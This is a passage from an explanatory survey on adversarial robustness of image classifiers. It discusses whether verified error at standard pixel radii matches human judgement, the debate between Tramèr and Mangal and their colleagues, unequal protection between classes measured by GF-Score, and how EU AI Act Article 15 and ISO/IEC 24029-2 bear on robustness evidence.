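Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a verified error of at most 13% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it returned the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Its error against human labels under the worst allowed change is therefore about 88% on that small sample, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points.

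The proofs are still valid because they concern only the original label. Verified error therefore does not bound the error rate as people would judge it.

The result at ε = 0.3 matters more for comparing methods, because this is a standard MNIST radius and several earlier tables use it. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues has a verified error of 8.05% at this radius, so it lacks proofs for at most about 8% of images. If an allowed change can make people see a new digit in 26% of images, then on at least about 18% of images the network is proved to give an answer that people would call wrong. The 26% comes from a small sample and could be off by several points, but even at half that value some of the proofs would guarantee mistakes. Below a certain point, a lower verified error at this radius therefore makes the classifier worse.

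Robust training made networks more likely to miss changes that alter the label people give an image. At ε = 0.3, the automated method changed the human label on 21 images. An undefended network gave the new label to 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it to none. The sample is tiny, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at increasing radii, and the networks' labels matched people's less often as the radius rose. Even a network trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

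The problem doesn't show up in standard error or verified error because the test set contains no images of this kind. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and crude features predict their labels unusually well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an eight, even after changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make networks rely less on such features by rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

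The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 that made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. The usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are well below these values, so the CIFAR-10 radii now in use are more likely to be too small than too large.

No single radius suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both at the same ℓ2 distance from the original. One replaces the goldfinch with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people hardly notice. A classifier that is robust at that distance gives the pineapple image the same label as the original, but a less robust one may change its label because of the noise. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that building one that always agrees with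 human labels is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier could use it to copy the label of the nearest known image.

### Robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues defend the norm-bounded attacker despite these objections. They grant that the model is too weak in one way, because real attackers ignore the limit, and too strong in another, because it gives the attacker control over every pixel. They mainly reply that a classifier in a security-critical system must at least resist small bounded changes. An attacker who can use glasses or stickers may also be able to make small pixel changes, and a classifier that fails against these is already insecure.

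Treating verified error as a minimum requirement answers the objection that attackers can go outside the radius. Failing the requirement is a reason to reject a classifier, but meeting it does not prove the classifier safe. Attack error is the better test for failure, because verified error also counts images that may be robust but lack a proof.

The requirement doesn't apply equally in every setting. An attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign has no control over individual pixels in the car's camera. If the radius is large enough that the correct label changes, as on MNIST at 0.4, a classifier should not meet the requirement. Mangal and colleagues' guarantee for accuracy under attack depends on the assumption that no allowed change alters the true label, and the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that this assumption can fail at radii researchers use.

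Mangal and colleagues also argue that work on norms helps researchers prepare for other threats. For example, researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and limit that angle, even though a set of rotated images doesn't fit any norm. The same methods then apply, but verified error has to be measured again because the figure for pixel changes doesn't cover rotations. Researchers also disagree about whether training against one kind of change helps against another. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did, while Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced robustness to other small changes.

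The two papers share a premise about measuring similarity but reach different conclusions. Mangal and colleagues say that nobody can specify in general, in a form a verifier could use, when two images mean the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. They conclude that norms are the workable basis for proofs. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that pursuing robustness within a norm may be a futile way to achieve robustness against arbitrary attacks. Both conclusions can be right, because a proof needs a precisely defined set of changes and no such set matches what people see.

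Another argument for robustness is that it has benefits beyond security. Mangal and colleagues cite studies of camera-guided systems in which more accurate perception allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system, and in which classifiers tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, and it does not make a classifier's verified error a measure of the whole vehicle's safety.

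### Unequal protection between classes

Verified error is an average over the test set, so it can hide a class with almost no protection. The invented classifier's 45% could come from a verified error of 40% on 900 pictures of vehicles and 90% on 100 pictures of pedestrians.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) measured such differences in 22 published networks, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. For each image, they take the probability the network gives the correct label, subtract the highest probability of any other label, and multiply by about 1.25. A misclassified image scores 0. They treat the product as a lower limit on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction and average it over each class. The score is therefore an average distance, closer to average certified radius than to verified error, which is the share of images without a proof.

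"Cat" was the lowest-scoring class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "dog" was the lowest in the other four. One network scored 0.488 overall, 0.652 for automobiles and 0.218 for cats. The networks were trained with different methods, so Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the images, in which cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive. Two of the ImageNet networks scored 0.000 on their weakest class, but scores for single ImageNet classes are very uncertain. ImageNet has only about 50 validation images per class, and at that sample size the error limit that Shah and colleagues derive is about 0.4 for 1,000 classes.

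Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks treat classes less equally, but this depends on how one measures inequality. The gap between the best and worst class was 0.435 for the network that scored 0.488 overall and 0.111 for one that scored 0.105. A network with scores near zero can't have a large gap. On their own relative measure, a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, the first network is more equal (0.142 against 0.194, where 0 is perfect equality).

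The scores are also less reliable than a verifier's proof because they depend on a temperature, a number that rescales the network's outputs before they become probabilities. Changing the temperature doesn't alter any predicted label, so the true distance to the nearest mistake stays the same. Yet when Shah and colleagues tuned it, the score of the best ImageNet network rose from 0.545 to 0.800. The scores are more useful for comparing classes within a network than as reliable distances.

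A developer can avoid these difficulties by computing verified error separately for each class, which needs no extra verification. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a verified error of 36% on one class has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With ImageNet's 50 images per class, the standard deviation is nearly 7 points. The 500-image samples common in smoothing research can't include every ImageNet class.

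### What current rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include some systems in healthcare, employment and law enforcement, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article sets no metrics or thresholds. It therefore doesn't require standard error or verified error by name.

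Something like standard error is the easier of the two to connect with the article's text. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a checklist, and one item under the third paragraph is whether the instructions for use document the accuracy metrics. The fifth paragraph, reproduced in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), covers adversarial examples. It requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. A provider could offer a low verified error as evidence of prevention, but the paragraph doesn't require a proof, and detection and response call for measures outside the classifier. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists insufficient accuracy, lack of robustness and adversarial input as separate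 risks under the article, so a good figure for one would not show that the others had been addressed.

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The closest international standard to verified error is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to its abstract, it focuses on how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. The abstract includes no error rate, radius or pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the EU had not yet adopted it as a European standard, and AI Standards Hub's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023) lists a draft European version. A third part of the series, still being planned in late 2025, should cover adversarial robustness and shifts in the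 data.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard could specify the right test. They compare two medical image classifiers. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers measured its performance under six kinds of adversarial attack. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A verified error at a small pixel radius would be relevant to the first classifier but would provide little evidence about whether the second works in another population. A provider who submits a verified error as evidence under Article 15 would therefore have to explain why its norm and radius match the input changes the system will encounter.
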